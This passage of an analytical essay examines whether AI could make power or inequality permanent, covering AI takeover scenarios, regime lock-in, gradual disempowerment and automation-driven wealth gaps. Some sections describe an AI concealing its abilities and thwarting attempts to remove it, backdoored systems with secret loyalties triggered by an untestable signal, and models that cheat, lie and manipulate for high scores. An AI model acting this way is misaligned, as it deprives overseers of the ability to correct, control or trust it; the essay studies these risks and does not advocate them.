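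Much of the dispute is about whether the AI systems would be conscious. Tremlett said that a world with no humans and many non-conscious AI systems should count as extinction. Another participant, David Manheim, thought the most likely outcome by default was a non-sentient AI pursuing some arbitrary goal, since nobody knows how to create sentience and people have little control over AI systems. Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote parts of *Better Futures*, put the chance of literal extinction this century at much less than 1%, in part because the debate's definition counted surviving AI as survival. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, put the chance that a misaligned system wipes out the biosphere at about 90% without a moratorium. Some of the gap between the two estimates comes from Colbourn's belief that AI successors would probably not matter morally, though he also expects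 a takeover where others do not.

Greaves makes an allowance for successors of comparable worth, but it would not cover machines without feelings, and a takeover by them could be worse than other forms of extinction. MacAskill notes that an AI civilization would plausibly keep aliens from settling our region. It would presumably also keep a new technological species from taking our place on Earth. The AI civilization would then be the only replacement for ours, so his discount for replacements would no longer apply. The table applies his probabilities to four cases, ignoring the harm to the people who die. Its last column compares the near-permanent regime with each kind of extinction.

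| Cause of extinction | Who could replace humans | Future value lost | Loss from the near-permanent regime, relative to this extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that spares other mammals | A new species or aliens | 25% | 180% |
| Disaster that ruins the Earth | Aliens | 50% | 90% |
| AI whose civilization is worth half of ours | That AI | 50% | 90% |
| AI whose civilization is worth nothing | That AI | 100% | 45% |

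How entrenched power compares with extinction therefore depends on the kind of extinction. On this measure, the regime may be worse than the pandemic, but it is about half as bad as a takeover by machines with no inner life, the same as before replacements were considered.

### Degrees of takeover

An AI takeover need not kill anyone. Forethought's paper includes a case in which a misaligned superintelligence creates a future of almost no value but conserves humans, as people have done with giant pandas. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilization's direction and of any realistic means of regaining it. It notes that people in this condition could be numerous and materially well off. Subjugation falls between death and comfortable powerlessness, with people surviving but the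 AI coercing them, exploiting them or keeping them in misery.

How a takeover could be reversed depends on which of these has happened. If everyone is dead, nobody can undo that, and a different civilization could arise only if the AI's own collapsed. Subjugated people would be alive, and most would want to escape. Their chances would depend on some weakness in the ruling system, such as a malfunction, a conflict between AI systems, or infrastructure that still needed human workers. People who were comfortable but powerless might face smaller physical obstacles, especially early on. But they might not want to risk their pleasant lives in a revolt, and after two or three generations few would know how to run a power station or a government. People could end up in this position without being conquered, by slowly handing decisions over to AI, a process researchers call gradual disempowerment.

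Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have now from how likely they are to recover it. People with almost no say this year may have a good chance of regaining it, while people who still hold elections may be losing their last chance to change anything. Sienicki and Sienicki also insist that a claim of permanence needs its own evidence. Failure to recover by a particular date shows only that recovery is slow, and anyone claiming permanence must still explain why recovery will never come.

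An opponent that works against recovery could prevent it. Rich people may lobby against a wealth tax, but rising inequality is not itself an agent that can plan against the next reform. Reformers who fail can usually try again with similar odds. A capable AI system that needed to stay in control could anticipate attempts to remove it, conceal its abilities, and use a failed revolt to identify the organizers.

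If each attempt at reform has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts works is about 88%. But if the opponent learns from each attempt, so that every failure halves the chance of the next, the total chance of success never exceeds about 19%, however many times people try. The exit rate falls over time, as it does for rulers who use each period in power to secure a longer one.

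Capable AI systems would not necessarily seek power or resist intervention, as Sienicki and Sienicki argue, though the instrumental convergence thesis gives a reason to expect it. Human dictators also learn from failed revolts. In this respect, entrenched power has more in common with an AI takeover than with inequality or a uniform culture. The remaining differences are how capable the ruler is and how much it still needs other people.

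### Recovering from a partial loss of control

If people lose control of AI only for a time, or only in some places, the outcome depends on what they can still do afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki express this as a probability. Let P be the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe involving AI, and Q the chance that, after such a catastrophe, humanity avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The chance of reaching one of those three outcomes by way of the catastrophe is then

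P × (1 − Q).

If the chance of a catastrophe (P) is 10% and the chance of recovering from it (Q) is 80%, the chance of a catastrophe without recovery is 2%. Raising Q to 90% cuts that to 1%, the same reduction as halving P. These numbers are illustrative, and Sienicki and Sienicki estimate neither P nor Q. They add a separate term for permanent disempowerment that happens without a catastrophe, because preparing to recover from disasters may not help against a slow transfer of authority.

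Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery, although the formula makes the two look independent. Suppose that a country's grid operators rely on an AI system to balance the electricity supply and to run the backup control center. If they lose control of the AI system, they lose the grid and the means of restoring it at once. A separate backup that engineers can operate by hand would raise Q, but only if the operators build it and train people to use it before anything goes wrong.

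## Whether AI could make entrenched power permanent

People have usually had some unplanned protection against bad government. Soldiers could refuse to shoot, a neighboring army could invade, and the ruler would eventually die. Sienicki and Sienicki expect anyone who claims that entrenched power would be permanent to explain why, as they do for an AI takeover. For a regime that runs on AI, that means examining what has ended other regimes and whether AI would prevent it.

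### What has ended regimes

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues discuss four things that can end entrenched power: foreign intervention, aging and death, new technology, and internal rebellion. They do not claim the list is complete.

Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without invading it. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

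Even a ruler whom nobody can overthrow eventually dies, and the successor may have different ideas. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, find that a crisis is especially likely when a dictator who has concentrated power in his own hands dies. Yet an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite before its publication, indicates that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if nobody aged. Presumably many dictators lose power in other ways before they grow old.

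Aging could have little effect on how long dictators rule on average and still matter a great deal for an AI regime. The rates at which independent causes remove rulers add up, so eliminating one cause makes little difference while the others remain. If dictators rule for 12 years on average and would rule for 16 without aging, then aging removes about 1 in 48 per year and everything else removes 1 in 16. If AI cut everything else to 1 in 1,000 but rulers still aged, they would last about 46 years on average. If AI also ended aging, they would last 1,000 years. An argument for permanence therefore has to address every way of losing power, because a single remaining one will usually determine how long the regime lasts.

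New technology tends to work more slowly, by changing what people value and which groups prosper. Rulers who depended on the old arrangement may then lose power. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favored hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread.

Internal rebellion can happen in two ways. The army or the security forces may lead a coup, or stand aside when they could have stopped one. Or rebels may win even though the regime's supporters fight them throughout. A regime could prevent the first by replacing its soldiers with AI, but it would need overwhelming strength to rule out the second.

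Historical data give a rough idea of how fast these causes have worked together. In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman found that ancient empires lasted a little over two hundred years on average and that their chance of collapse did not depend on age, staying slightly below 1 in 200 per year. In *The Vulnerability of Aging States* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues found instead that among hundreds of premodern states, the risk of ending rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then leveled off, so states did not become safer with age in either study.

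About half of regime changes in modern autocracies lead to another autocracy, according to data on 280 autocratic regimes that Geddes, Wright and Frantz compiled in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*. If each autocratic regime lasted 20 years on average and half of them gave way to another autocracy, a country would spend about 40 years under autocracy before it got out. In later work, Geddes and colleagues find that military-led regimes don't last as long as civilian ones. Concentrating power in one person makes military regimes more durable but shortens the lives of party-led regimes.

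None of the regimes in these studies had AI that could replace their soldiers and officials. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that past instability is not strong evidence against future stability, though it shows how many things a lasting regime would have to prevent.

### How AI might close the exits

The argument that AI could make entrenched power permanent assumes that AGI exists and that someone with ample resources wants to use it to keep a regime stable. The regime then needs a goal that does not decay, agents that keep pursuing that goal, and enough power to stop anyone who interferes.

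A founder's intentions usually decay because nobody can ask him what he meant. Writing helped preserve intentions, but the Bible contains too little detail for anyone to know what its writers would have thought about today's technologies. An AGI system could spend a long time learning the founder's views, including how they apply to awkward cases, and then rule on new ones. If scientists learned to copy a whole human brain into a computer, the copy could answer for the founder.

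Computers can also store such a system almost without error. Suppose each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of corruption between checks. A computer that keeps three copies and uses the majority value will get the bit wrong about 0.03% of the time, or about 0.001% with five copies. More efficient codes do better still. The method fails if one event, such as an earthquake, damages all the copies at once, so the regime would spread them across the world and replace any it lost.

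But storing a goal perfectly does not guarantee the same behavior forever, because a governing system must keep learning, and in humans learning sometimes changes values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the regime could keep an untouched copy of the original system and restart it for every important decision. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

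Even an untouched copy has to learn about a case before ruling on it, and the briefing could sway it. The regime could restart many copies, give each the evidence in a different order and compare their answers. If the order changed the answer, something irrelevant was influencing the decision. Other systems, such as those doing research, would need long experience to be useful. The regime could have less experienced copies supervise them, approving or blocking their work without absorbing all the same ideas. If some argument still kept corrupting the copies, a sufficiently fearful regime could ban that argument, all philosophy, or even technological progress. But a ban on progress might eventually end the regime by preventing it from leaving the Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

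All of this requires AI systems that reliably pursue an intended goal, which nobody yet knows how to build. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime would face an easier version of this problem than AI developers do now, because it would need only human-level systems. It could spend a lot of time and money on testing because it would have no competitors to keep up with, and it might accept a system whose values were only close to its own.

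With such loyal systems, the regime could automate its army, police and civil service, leaving no insiders who could lead a coup or let one happen. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training a close AI imitation of himself and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. These copies might quarrel, since a copy of a human mind could care more about its own happiness than about that of the other copies. Finnveden and colleagues therefore expect purpose-built systems to be more dependable than copies of people.

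A revolt by ordinary citizens would fail if the regime were strong enough and knew enough about what they were doing. To show that a regime could afford this much surveillance, Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme case in which one AI system watches each person all the time. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power at least roughly equal to a human brain's, or nearly $90,000 a year for each person watched. The price of computation has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. Another decade at that pace would bring the yearly cost down to between $300 and $15,000, and Finnveden and colleagues also expect AGI to make society much richer.

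They doubt that a regime would need to go that far. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or escaping into space to found a competing civilization. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a highly centralized world might have flaws that let a hacker cause trouble everywhere at once.

MacAskill thinks surveillance might become unnecessary. He expects AI systems to make up most of the beings in a future society, and their designers to choose their preferences. Parents or governments might eventually be able to choose children's preferences too. A dictator could then rule a population that sincerely approved of him. He would not need to suppress revolts, and new generations would no longer bring new values.

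AI systems do not age, and medical advances might stop human rulers from aging too, so the regime could avoid succession. A dominant regime could also withstand new technology. Inventions have overturned political orders in the past by giving some groups an advantage, but Finnveden and colleagues find it implausible that any invention could let a powerless faction overtake a regime with unlimited loyal AI workers. They also expect inventions to stop once a civilization reaches technological maturity.

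Foreign intervention is harder to rule out because the regime must have no strong rivals. Finnveden and colleagues assume a regime with uncontested military and economic dominance, then argue that it could keep that position. They claim only that a regime could last for millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. The world is currently far from such dominance, since no country earns more than a quarter of global income and no company as much as 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an overview from a careers advice organization.

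They are most confident that goals could be stored and that a dominant regime could keep its dominance. They are less sure that AI systems could be made fully loyal and kept that way, since they know of no credible objection but cannot exclude every source of drift. They are especially confident about a civilization that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up progress entirely. They give at least a 20% probability that a society lasting a trillion years is feasible, and think it more likely than not if no aliens interfere.

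These claims are about feasibility, not likelihood. Someone could accept all of them and still think that no government would ever choose to build such a regime, or that none would become dominant. The argument shows that the end of every earlier regime is no reason to be confident that entrenched power must end.

### Lock-in escape velocity

Rulers could make their power permanent in stages. MacAskill describes rulers who secure their power for 10 years, then 20, then 40, a process he calls lock-in escape velocity. A regime would reach escape velocity if it strengthened its position faster than threats to it accumulated.

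MacAskill attaches no probabilities to the terms, so the following ones are illustrative. Suppose that the rulers have a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years, and that this chance halves in each later term because they use each one to prepare for the next. Their chance of never losing power is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …,

which settles at about 81%, the counterpart of the 19% limit for reformers whose opponent learns from each attempt. It cannot fall below 80%, because the chances of losing power (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on) add up to 20% however many terms there are. If the chance instead stays at 10% in every term, the sum grows without limit, and the probability of lasting forever is zero.

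| Terms completed | Total years in power | Chance of still ruling, 10% risk every term | Chance of still ruling, risk halves each term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 310 | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |
| 20 | about 10 million | 12% | 81% |

Rulers who face a constant risk of losing power are certain to fall eventually, but perhaps not before civilization ends. If the risk does halve, the first term matters most. The rulers' chance of permanence would be about 51% if they had started with a 30% chance of losing power. People trying to prevent such a regime would have the best odds at the beginning, when it might look no more permanent than many others.

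An AI regime's risk of losing power might keep falling because each stretch of safety would give it time to test its AI systems, replace more of its human staff and learn from failed revolts. But the premodern states studied by Scheffer and colleagues became more fragile over their first two centuries. Scheffer and colleagues suggest growing complexity and inequality as possible causes. These could also weaken an AI regime, though nobody has observed one through even one term.

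Rulers might have ordinary reasons to begin entrenching their power. MacAskill argues that staying in power helps people protect whatever they value, and that stepping aside risks leaving the world to someone worse. Finnveden and colleagues add that AI could speed up technological change and shifts of power so much that decades of turmoil might fit into a few years. Leaders who wanted only to stay in power until they died of old age might then need institutions far more stable than today's. Once they had set up surveillance and constant checks on the government's AI, they might need little more to extend their rule for another few centuries.

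### Losing influence without a coup

Power can also become entrenched gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that incremental AI progress could erode human influence over the economy, culture and government until people can no longer recover it, even without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI system. Each company or ministry that replaces people with AI may have a good reason of its own to do so.

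Rulers listen to the people they rule partly for moral and legal reasons, but also because governments need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Strikes and mutinies hurt governments that depend on workers and soldiers. If AI systems did the work and the fighting, and taxes came mostly from the companies that owned those systems, people could still strike and protest, but rulers would lose a strong reason to listen.

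Governments funded mainly by oil revenue already show a mild form of this. They can pay their officials and police without taxing most citizens, and many allow those citizens little say. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy long before it found oil, which suggests that institutions that protect people's influence may survive if they are in place before the money arrives. Oil states still need human police, so their citizens have more leverage than they would against a fully automated state.

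*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this account along with Kasirzadeh's accumulative one. It finds that gradual scenarios commonly assume, explicitly or not, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This is a substantial assumption, because voters who lost their jobs would still have votes for a while and might use them to tax AI companies, limit automation or slow development. A slow decline gives people more time to notice and respond than a coup would. How much this helps depends on whether they act before their votes and strikes stop mattering, and on whether any one country could safely slow down while others did not. Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination as well as regulation and research.

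Gradual disempowerment explains how people might lose power better than it explains why they could never regain it. If a tax office failed after handing its work to AI, the government could hire people again, as long as some still knew how to do the job. For the loss to be permanent, something must also keep the new arrangement in place, whether that is a ruling group, AI systems with goals of their own, or competition that harms any country that tries to reverse course. Gradual disempowerment could then end in one of the regimes that Finnveden and colleagues describe.

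Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, discussed such paths in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The host understood her to believe that focusing on active power grabs misses other important ways for power to concentrate. The same few people could benefit from both power grabs and these other paths. A leader who relied on AI for its efficiency might later find that he no longer needed his ministers or generals.

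### Evidence from present systems

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known statistical study of AI and political control, combined records of Chinese government contracts for facial recognition with data on local unrest. After unrest, local authorities bought more of the technology, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then developed more software for both government and commercial customers, so repression and innovation reinforced each other.

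The study used the weather, which influences whether people go out to protest, to separate the effect of the cameras from other differences between places. It is careful evidence that AI can make protest less common, but it covers only a few years in one country, and a government that faces fewer protests won't necessarily last longer. China's facial recognition also depends on human officers to make arrests, and those officers could still refuse.

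Democracies use similar tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that support authoritarian practices under different kinds of government, following each through ten stages from design to use. The features that made the systems dangerous included overreliance on automated decisions, large merged databases, infrastructure shared by civilian and military users, and gaps in oversight. These features did not correspond neatly to the type of government, and the systems could be dangerous without being highly accurate or advanced.

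That finding is more relevant to how entrenchment could start than to whether it would be permanent. A government that already combined its citizens' tax, travel and police records would have less to build if it later wanted to suppress opposition. But the systems compared assist human officials, and a regime that relies on officials can still lose their support. Neither study describes a case in which AI has made it impossible for internal rebellion to end a regime.

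Any probability for the extreme case has to rely on judgment. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post published in November on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and that the alignment problem is solved, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. It combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and nonplus gives wide ranges.

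Most of that 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader are less likely, at about 8% in total, mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see the danger and has the means to intervene.

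If someone thought there was a 50% chance that both conditions would hold, this estimate would contribute about 12 percentage points to their overall probability. If superintelligence arrived but alignment failed, the danger of AI takeover would be greater and the danger of rule by a few people would be smaller. The forecast is also about who gains control, and whether they could keep it depends on what could end their rule.

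MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction and AI takeover. These would include good institutions that last as well as tyrannies, so this is not an estimate of how likely a permanent dictatorship is. He presents the estimate as his own view and does not derive it from data.

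### Rivals and AI that rulers cannot verify

The argument that AI could make power permanent is least convincing on competition. The grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, named lock-in as a weak point in his own case. He thought that even if death, disasters and new inventions no longer disturbed societies, people and states might go on competing, which would keep the world changing. The economist Robin Hanson expects something similar in the settlement of space. His 1998 paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons* describes a wave of varied colonists in which selection favors those that spread fastest, whatever values their founders hoped to preserve.

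Rivalry weakens more than one step of the argument. A regime without competitors can use slow, inefficient AI because it is easy to understand, spend years testing each system, and forbid any idea that might cause drift. A regime with competitors has to keep up. If it bans new research, a neighbor that doesn't may soon have better weapons, and if it rushes to adopt the best AI available, it may not be able to check whether that AI is loyal.

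MacAskill replies that technology might come to favor defenders so strongly that even weak states could hold their territory indefinitely, though he concedes that such periods have been temporary so far, since attackers eventually found ways around castles and trenches. He adds that rival powers might agree on a treaty and build their military AI to enforce it, provided that each side could verify the other's systems. In either case, the world could contain several entrenched regimes instead of one, each free to control its own population. Their subjects might still learn how other people lived, as Caplan says Soviet party members did, but this would matter less if the regimes no longer relied on human members.

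Hanson raises another objection, which applies even to a regime without rivals. *The Age of Em* (2016) argues that software becomes more fragile and harder to change as its developers keep adapting it to new conditions. An AI bureaucracy that had patched its procedures for centuries might become brittle in the same way. Finnveden and colleagues propose regularly resetting systems to a state the regime has thoroughly tested, which should help with software that accumulates errors. It helps less when the world has changed, because a reset system must learn everything that has happened since that state was tested. A regime could limit the problem by allowing very little to change, but only if nobody outside could force change on it.

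Rulers may also be unable to tell whether their AI is loyal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A general might automate his army with systems that an engineer had secretly trained to obey someone else. Testing would catch careless sabotage, but a careful saboteur could make the hidden behavior depend on a signal that the testers could not produce. For example, the system might act only when shown the prime factors of an enormous number, which are practically impossible to find but easy to check. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this problem and hope that the regime could inspect a system's internal workings, or supervise it closely whenever an unfamiliar input appeared.

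Recent experience gives little reason for confidence in today's training methods. Paul Christiano co-invented a widely used method for training AI on human feedback. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a series of lectures from November, he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He reports that when developers penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks no available fix is reliable yet. A ruler who replaced his soldiers with such systems would be rid of people who might disobey him for reasons he could understand, but the machines might behave well only while he was testing them.

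Unreliable AI might make a careful dictator hesitate, and it might bring down a careless one. But it would be a poor way for his subjects to escape him. When human soldiers abandon a ruler, his subjects sometimes gain a better government, because the soldiers have families among them. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if alignment fails, the likely result is misaligned AI ruling the world, not a return to ordinary politics. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Less reliable AI therefore makes a permanent human dictatorship less likely, but makes it more likely that the dictator and his subjects both lose power to the AI.

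## Whether AI-driven inequality could be undone

Unlike a dictatorship, inequality can last without anyone defending it, because parents pass property, schooling and connections on to their children. One measure of how hard inequality is to undo is how quickly these advantages fade when nobody tries to remove them. Florence's tax records go back far enough to estimate this.

### Florentine families since 1427

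In 1427, the Florentine Republic surveyed the occupations and property of about 10,000 households. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, used surnames to link this survey to the city's tax records for 2011. They estimated how much the people with each surname earned and owned in 1427, then tested whether people with the more prosperous surnames were still better off in 2011. About 800 surnames appeared in both sources, and about 52,000 taxpayers in 2011 had one of them.

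People who share a surname with high earners from 1427 are still slightly better off today. Those whose namesakes earned 10% more in 1427 earn about 0.4% more today, an elasticity of 0.04. Taxpayers with a surname at the 90th percentile of 1427 earnings earn about 5% more than those with a surname at the 10th percentile. The same comparison for wealth gives a gap of 12%.

These gaps are small, but they imply that advantages fade slowly. If a constant share b of any advantage passes from parents to children, a share b²⁰ remains after the roughly twenty generations since 1427. For b²⁰ to equal 0.04, b must be about 0.85, which means that an advantage halves about every 130 years. The elasticity between parents and children in modern Florence is only 0.46, and at that rate less than a millionth of the original advantage would remain.

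Barone and Mocetti attribute this partly to much lower mobility in the past. They tentatively credit schooling and the welfare state with some of the increase since then, noting that 78% of Italians were illiterate in 1861. In an interview about the study, they call for accessible education and for regulation that stops people from profiting from privileged positions.

Del Pizzo, Nybom and Stuhler (2026), in *Indirect Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility*, offer a different explanation, which is that families pass on several traits at different rates. A trait passed on at a rate of one-fifth per generation has almost vanished after three generations, while one passed on at four-fifths takes about twenty to fade as far. Surname studies give most weight to the slowest-fading traits, so they overstate how closely ordinary children resemble their parents, but they can be a good guide to the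 very long run. The slow-fading trait is often race or region. Comparing families within one city should remove much of the regional effect.

Name-based estimates also depend on who is in the samples, as Santavirta and Stuhler (2024) show with Finnish and American records in *Name-Based Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility*. Barone and Mocetti found no present-day taxpayers for just over half of the surnames from 1427. When they assumed that the missing families had kept none of their advantage, the elasticities fell to 0.016 for earnings and 0.010 for wealth, and the earnings figure became hard to distinguish from zero.

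Other findings about the lasting effects of the distant past have held up less well. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) re-examined 30 studies that link conditions in a place today to conditions there long ago. Neighboring places resemble one another, so a study of 200 towns contains much less independent evidence than a study of 200 unrelated places would. After Conley and Kelly corrected for this, only two of the 30 effects were significant at the usual 5% level. Their correction does not apply directly to Barone and Mocetti's study of families in a single city, but Barone and Mocetti ran a comparable check by shuffling the surnames among the 2011 taxpayers a million times. Fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced a link as strong as the one in the real data. The Florentine effect is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

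### What has narrowed the gap

The Florentine study tracks which families are ahead, not how far ahead they are. The gap between rich and poor could stay the same for centuries while families traded places. The historian Walter Scheidel examines that gap in *The Great Leveler*. In *Stability vs. Equality?*, the economist Dirk Niepelt quotes Scheidel's conclusion that four kinds of violent rupture have flattened inequality: mass-mobilization war, transformative revolution, state failure and lethal pandemics. Stability favored the rich, from the Egypt of the pharaohs to Victorian England.

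These ruptures reduced inequality in different ways. Governments fighting mass wars taxed the rich heavily, and revolutionaries seized property. When states collapsed, so did the offices and laws that had protected fortunes. Plagues killed workers but left the land intact, so survivors could demand higher wages. Barone and Mocetti point out that Florence went through great upheavals after 1427, but no revolution that overturned its whole social order.

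Roberto Iacono, reviewing the book in the London School of Economics' *Book Review* (2018), objects that this account leaves no room for peaceful leveling through democratic policy. In *Be Careful What You Wish For?* (*Michigan Law Review*), Avi-Yonah and Avi-Yonah reply to Scheidel that the United States did reduce inequality peacefully in the twentieth century, although doing so was difficult and usually required bipartisan support.

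Scheidel agrees that policy mattered. In an interview excerpted in Boing Boing's *History's solutions to runaway inequality* (2018), he says that modernization alone did not narrow the gap, and that it took very high income and estate taxes, strong unions and intrusive regulation. It is still disputed whether voters would have obtained these without the world wars, and there is no way to test this directly. According to Iacono, Scheidel argues that even in Sweden, which stayed out of the fighting, war mobilization prepared the way for the welfare state. Thomas Piketty, the economist best known for documenting inequality, now emphasizes a longer trend. Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* (2022) describes his later work as showing that the world has become relatively more equal since the end of the eighteenth century.

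Scheidel's account implies that people can undo inequality only by accepting harms that few would choose, while his critics think ordinary politics can do it. Both accounts describe societies that needed most people's work.

### What changes when owners no longer need workers

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that capital's need for workers has kept inherited wealth in check. A worker gets little use out of a third hammer, so as the rich accumulate capital, each additional machine earns less and each hour of labor earns more. In developed countries, capital's share of national income has stayed between 20% and 40%. Trammell and Patel conclude that Piketty was wrong to think that accumulation alone had driven inequality in the past. But if AI and robots could do every job, a new robot would not need a worker, and capital's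 share of income would rise toward 100%.

Income would then be at least as unequal as wealth is now. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded stock. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the American income Gini to rise above 0.75, because poorer families hold much of their wealth in ordinary houses, which would not become more productive with AI.

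After that, the gap could keep growing. A fortune's annual growth rate is its rate of return times the share of that return its owner saves. Suppose two families both earn 10% a year, but the richer one saves 80% of its return and the poorer one 60%, so their fortunes grow by 8% and 6% a year. If the richer family starts with ten times as much, it will have about 65 times as much after a century and about 420 times as much after two. Its advantage grows more than sixfold each century, whereas advantages in Florence shrank by about half every 130 years. Trammell and Patel add that the rich also tend to earn higher returns, partly because they can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

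Today, an heir who squanders a fortune can still work, and so can his children. In a fully automated economy, they could almost never earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to use trusts that limit how fast heirs can spend.

The table applies the assumption of full automation to what has narrowed inequality in the past.

| What narrowed inequality | How it worked | What full automation would change |
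|---|---|---|
| Mass war | Governments needed soldiers and factory workers, and taxed the rich to pay for the war | Machines could fight and produce |
| Revolution | Rebels seized property | Rebels might face an army of robots |
| State collapse | The rich lost the state's protection | Owners might have machines to guard their property |
| Plague | Scarce workers won higher wages | Machines could replace the dead workers |
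| Unions | Strikes stopped production | Production would continue |
| Schooling | Poor children learned skills that employers paid for | Employers would have little need for those skills |
| Taxation | The state took part of the rich's income and wealth | It would still work if the state could collect |

All of this depends on machines replacing labor almost completely. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) scrutinizes the claims that labor's share of income will go to zero and that only a global progressive tax on capital could then contain inequality. He finds that the argument mixes several issues, including how easily machines can replace workers, how quickly equipment wears out and who really pays a tax.

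Replaceability is the most important of these. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that if some important services still needed people, demand for those people would soar, and labor's share of income could even rise. Unions and schooling would then keep much of their power to reduce inequality. On the normal-technology view, that situation could last for decades.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

People could come to depend on a handful of companies for AI long before full automation. In *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared* (ICML 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues call this "AI Lock-In" and consider it already under way. They say heavy reliance on AI erodes people's skills and leaves individuals, societies and countries exposed when a system fails or a foreign supplier withdraws it.

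Dependence on AI is a weaker condition than lock-in as defined earlier, because it does not settle the long-run future. A hospital that relies on one company's model can switch to another if it pays for adapting its software, testing the replacement and retraining its staff. Lost skills take longer to recover. If a country stopped training radiologists, it might need ten or twenty years to rebuild the profession, or longer if no experienced teachers were left. Even then, the dependence would last for decades, which is shorter than the two centuries that the average ancient empire lasted.

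Switching is only this cheap while another supplier exists. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes how the alternatives might disappear in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). AI services can reach customers anywhere, and almost every industry could come to need them, so a few companies might supply much of the world's cognitive labor. They could then punish a firm or an entire country by cutting off access, the equivalent of a national strike. Carvalho says this danger depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up with the leading models, so he gives competition policy a central role. That policy requires a government willing and able to act against its own suppliers.

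### Whether a state could still tax

A government that can still tax the owners of capital could reverse even extreme inequality. In the example of the two families, a 25% tax on the richer family's investment income would cut the growth of its fortune from 8% to 6% a year and stop the gap from widening. A 50% tax would cut growth to 4%, and the gap would halve about every 36 years, even if the government wasted the money. Giving the revenue to poorer families would close the gap faster. This calculation assumes that the rich neither change how much they save nor move their money abroad.

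Trammell and Patel think that, as long as democracy lasts, full automation should make redistribution easier in some respects. Governments would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage them to work, and voters tend to see inherited income as less deserved than wages. Taxes on large inheritances should also reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would, since about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer.

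But taxing capital would also slow growth more than it does now, because growth in an automated economy would depend on accumulating more capital. The legal scholar Daniel Hemel (2024) explains in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* why no simple rule settles how much to tax. A tax on existing wealth cannot change past decisions to save, so taking all of it would be justified if history were about to end. But history will continue, and people who see one such tax will expect another and save less.

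Capital can also leave a country that raises taxes. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries who responds to a tax increase in one by putting all new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, it takes about a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other. If it earns 100%, as it might in a rapidly growing automated economy, it takes a year. Today, a tax haven's small population limits its economy, so other countries can sanction it. An automated haven could outgrow them and become too powerful to sanction.

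Land and minerals cannot be moved abroad to avoid tax, but natural resources provide only about 5% of global income. Taxing them could fund basic support for everyone, particularly if total income grew many times over, but it would do little to reduce inequality. To reduce it, a government would need the legal power to tax and either cooperation from other countries or some way to keep capital at home.

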